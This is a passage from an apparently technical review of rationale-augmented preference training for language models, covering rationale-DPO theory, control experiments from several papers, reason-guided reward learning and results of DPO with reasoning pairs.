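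The theorem is about a model that predicts the label from the explanation, whereas Rationale-DPO gives the model the label and trains it to write the explanation. The bound would be relevant to a reward model that received an explanation with every new pair, but a language model answering a question receives no explanation.

The condition on $\eta$ is also very hard to meet. The entropy is zero only if the label determines the explanation, which allows at most two different explanations in the whole dataset, and these would merely restate the label. The proof applies to the whole dataset, so the entropies of independent explanations add up. If each has entropy $h$ given its label, together they contribute $nh$, and the bound can't fall below $\sqrt{2v^2h}$ however many records there are. For a loss between 0 and 1, $v$ can be ½. With eight equally likely explanations for each label, the bound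 then exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

Another theorem in the paper gives the amount of information an explanation adds about the label (the recorded preference) when the prompt and responses are already known. If raters split evenly on a pair, an explanation that supports the label 90% of the time adds about 0.53 bits, and one that always supports it adds a full bit. The calculation is correct, but this information is redundant because the training data already contain the label.

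A language model wrote the explanations in these experiments after reading the label, without asking the rater anything. They can include what the model already knew about why people tend to prefer one answer to another, but they can't reveal what this particular rater was thinking. A rater who writes "I chose this for its tone" gives information that the label lacks. Human explanations could therefore be much more valuable than the model's, though they would cost more to collect.

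### Separating content from extra training

Rationale-DPO gives the model an additional SFT task that the DPO baseline lacks. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) showed in *Critique Fine-Tuning* that, even without a preference loss, training on text about answers can improve a model's own answers in mathematics. Their model reads a question and an often incorrect answer, and learns to write GPT-4o's critique of that answer. At test time, it gets only a question to solve.

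Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques raised its average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8 to 57.1, while SFT on GPT-4o's own answers reached 50.4. Shorter critiques still gave 55.2, so longer training texts don't account for the advantage. The explanation term in rationale-DPO might therefore have produced some of the gain without DPO. This result doesn't settle the question, because GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques, was better at mathematics than the model trained on them, whereas Mistral was trained mostly on its own explanations.

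Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran more refined controls. They used SFT to teach three small models to answer multiple-choice questions, with rationales from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They then moved the rationale or shuffled its words. The results are averages over the three models and three datasets.

| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
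| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |

Wadhwa and colleagues found that rationales helped most when they came after the answer, where the model couldn't use them to work the answer out. In that position, word order hardly mattered. A few key words, picked for their influence on the answer, worked as well as the full rationale, while words picked with Word2Vec, a simple measure of similarity in meaning, gave no gain. Meaningless tokens placed before the answer raised accuracy somewhat, but never to the level reached with real rationales.

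In rationale-DPO, too, the explanation comes after the preference it explains. The effect might therefore come from a few words such as "direct" and "concise" rather than from any argument. Exchanging whole explanations between pairs can't test this, because it also removes the relevant words. A developer could find out more by running the following on the same pairs, with plain DPO as the baseline:

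- **DPO with an SFT term on the chosen responses**, matched for the number of tokens and their weight. This measures the effect of extra likelihood training in general.
- **SFT on the explanations alone.** If it does as well as rationale-DPO, the preference loss contributes little.
- **DPO with neutral descriptions** of both responses that don't indicate which is better. This measures the effect of practice in writing about pairs.
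- **DPO with the words of each explanation in random order.** If the gain survives, coherent explanations are unnecessary.
- **DPO with explanations that never mention length**, scored by a judge that corrects for it.

If rationale-DPO with the full explanations clearly beats the first four, and the fifth still beats plain DPO, we could reasonably conclude that the reasons themselves help and that brevity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

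### Letting the reason change the reward

Rationale-DPO leaves the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses unchanged. Suppose the chosen response is both more accurate and shorter, and the rationale mentions only accuracy. The DPO term still rewards any change that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, including a general preference for short text. Training on the rationale can counteract this only indirectly, through the parameters that the two loss terms share.

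*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses the reason more directly, to determine which features of the compared behaviour a separate reward model should count. The method represents each reason as a direction in the model's embedding space and trains the reward model to score behaviour along that direction, with less weight on everything else. In the example, if accuracy and brevity were separate coordinates and the chosen response scored 1 higher on each, the reason "more accurate" would give weight to the difference in accuracy and discount the difference in brevity.

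Adding written rationales to the loss addresses the stylistic shortcuts that Curci and colleagues studied. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy when such accidental correlations change between training and testing. They compared sequences of actions by agents rather than written responses, so it's unclear how well the method would work for language models. The method also needs a separate reward model, which DPO avoids.

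### Preference pairs that contain reasoning

When the reasoning is part of the response, the DPO loss needs no new term. If a response consists of a rationale $\rho$ followed by an answer $a$, its log-probability is

$$\log\pi_\theta(\rho,a\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(\rho\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\rho).$$

The margin therefore also splits into a part for the rationales and a part for the answers, and the longer part tends to dominate. Suppose each rationale has 100 tokens and each answer has two. If training moves the log-probabilities of the two rationales apart by an average of 0.2 per token, this adds 2 to the margin at $\beta=0.1$. If the correct answer also loses 1 in log-probability relative to the wrong one, each measured after its own rationale, this subtracts only 0.1. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.14 even though the model has become worse at drawing the right conclusion. Developers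 should therefore measure the accuracy of the final answers separately.

The developer also has to decide what makes one rationale better than another. Pang and colleagues, who added a likelihood term to DPO for reasoning problems, judged each solution by its final answer. Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, score the rationale itself by how probable it makes the correct answer:

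1. Train two copies of a model on different halves of an instruction dataset, so that they reason somewhat differently.
2. Have each copy write a rationale for a question, and have both copies revise each rationale.
3. Give every rationale to a third model, trained on the whole dataset, and record the probability it assigns to the correct answer.
4. Run DPO with the higher-scoring rationale as the chosen response, separately for first drafts and revisions.

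This method needs correct answers but no human judgements of rationales. With Llama-3-8B, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 5 percentage points on five datasets covering mathematics and common sense. However, a rationale that just states the correct answer will score well even if its reasoning is poor. Near-ties are also a problem because DPO receives the same label whether the scores are 0.91 and 0.90 or 0.91 and 0.10.

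*Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* (2026) scores reasoning and response separately and combines the scores in a weighted ranking, so that better reasoning decides between responses of similar quality. Other papers adapt the pairs to narrower tasks. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025) samples 15 rationales per model for each news article and builds pairs from them. In *Ranking Free RAG* (2025), which concerns document retrieval, each side of a pair contains a piece of evidence and a rationale for selecting it. The paper proves that DPO converges to the best policy for such pairs, but this is the usual population optimum of DPO, applied to a longer response, and it depends on the same assumptions about the data.

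The source of the rationales also matters. *ExPO* (2025) tried expert-written reasoning as the chosen response and the model's own reasoning as the rejected one. The training loss became very low, but the model did not perform well. The paper attributes this to the expert text being much less probable under the model than its own text. For example, if the log-probability of an expert solution rises from −300 to −250 while that of the rejected one does not change, the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 5 and the loss is below 0.01, but the model still has practically no chance of writing the expert solution. *ExPO* instead shows the model the correct answer, asks it to explain how to reach that answer, and uses this explanation as the chosen response.

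Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *POVQA*, compare SFT with SFT followed by DPO on a dataset of 239 questions about 12 films, where each question has a human-written rationale and answer. They condensed each second of film into one image and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text. They ran SFT on the rationales and answers, then DPO on pairs of complete responses, with the SFT model as the reference. The score is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

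| Training | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.212 |
| SFT | 0.550 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.543 |

SFT produced all of the gain in the best score. The researchers tried four ways of condensing the images in training and testing. In three of the four test conditions, DPO lowered F1 in nine of twelve comparisons, though most of the changes were small. The rationales' similarity to the human-written ones rose from 0.533 before training to 0.597 in the best DPO run, but the best SFT run also reached 0.597.

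Dahal and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study and note that DPO can be unstable with so few preferences. They report single runs without any measure of variation, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is right.

The rationales may contribute little even to the large gain from SFT. None of the three main training conditions used answers alone, and a model can raise its F1 considerably by learning to write short answers in the expected style. A developer with similar data should run SFT both with and without the rationales, and keep the DPO stage only if it improves accuracy on held-out questions across several random seeds.
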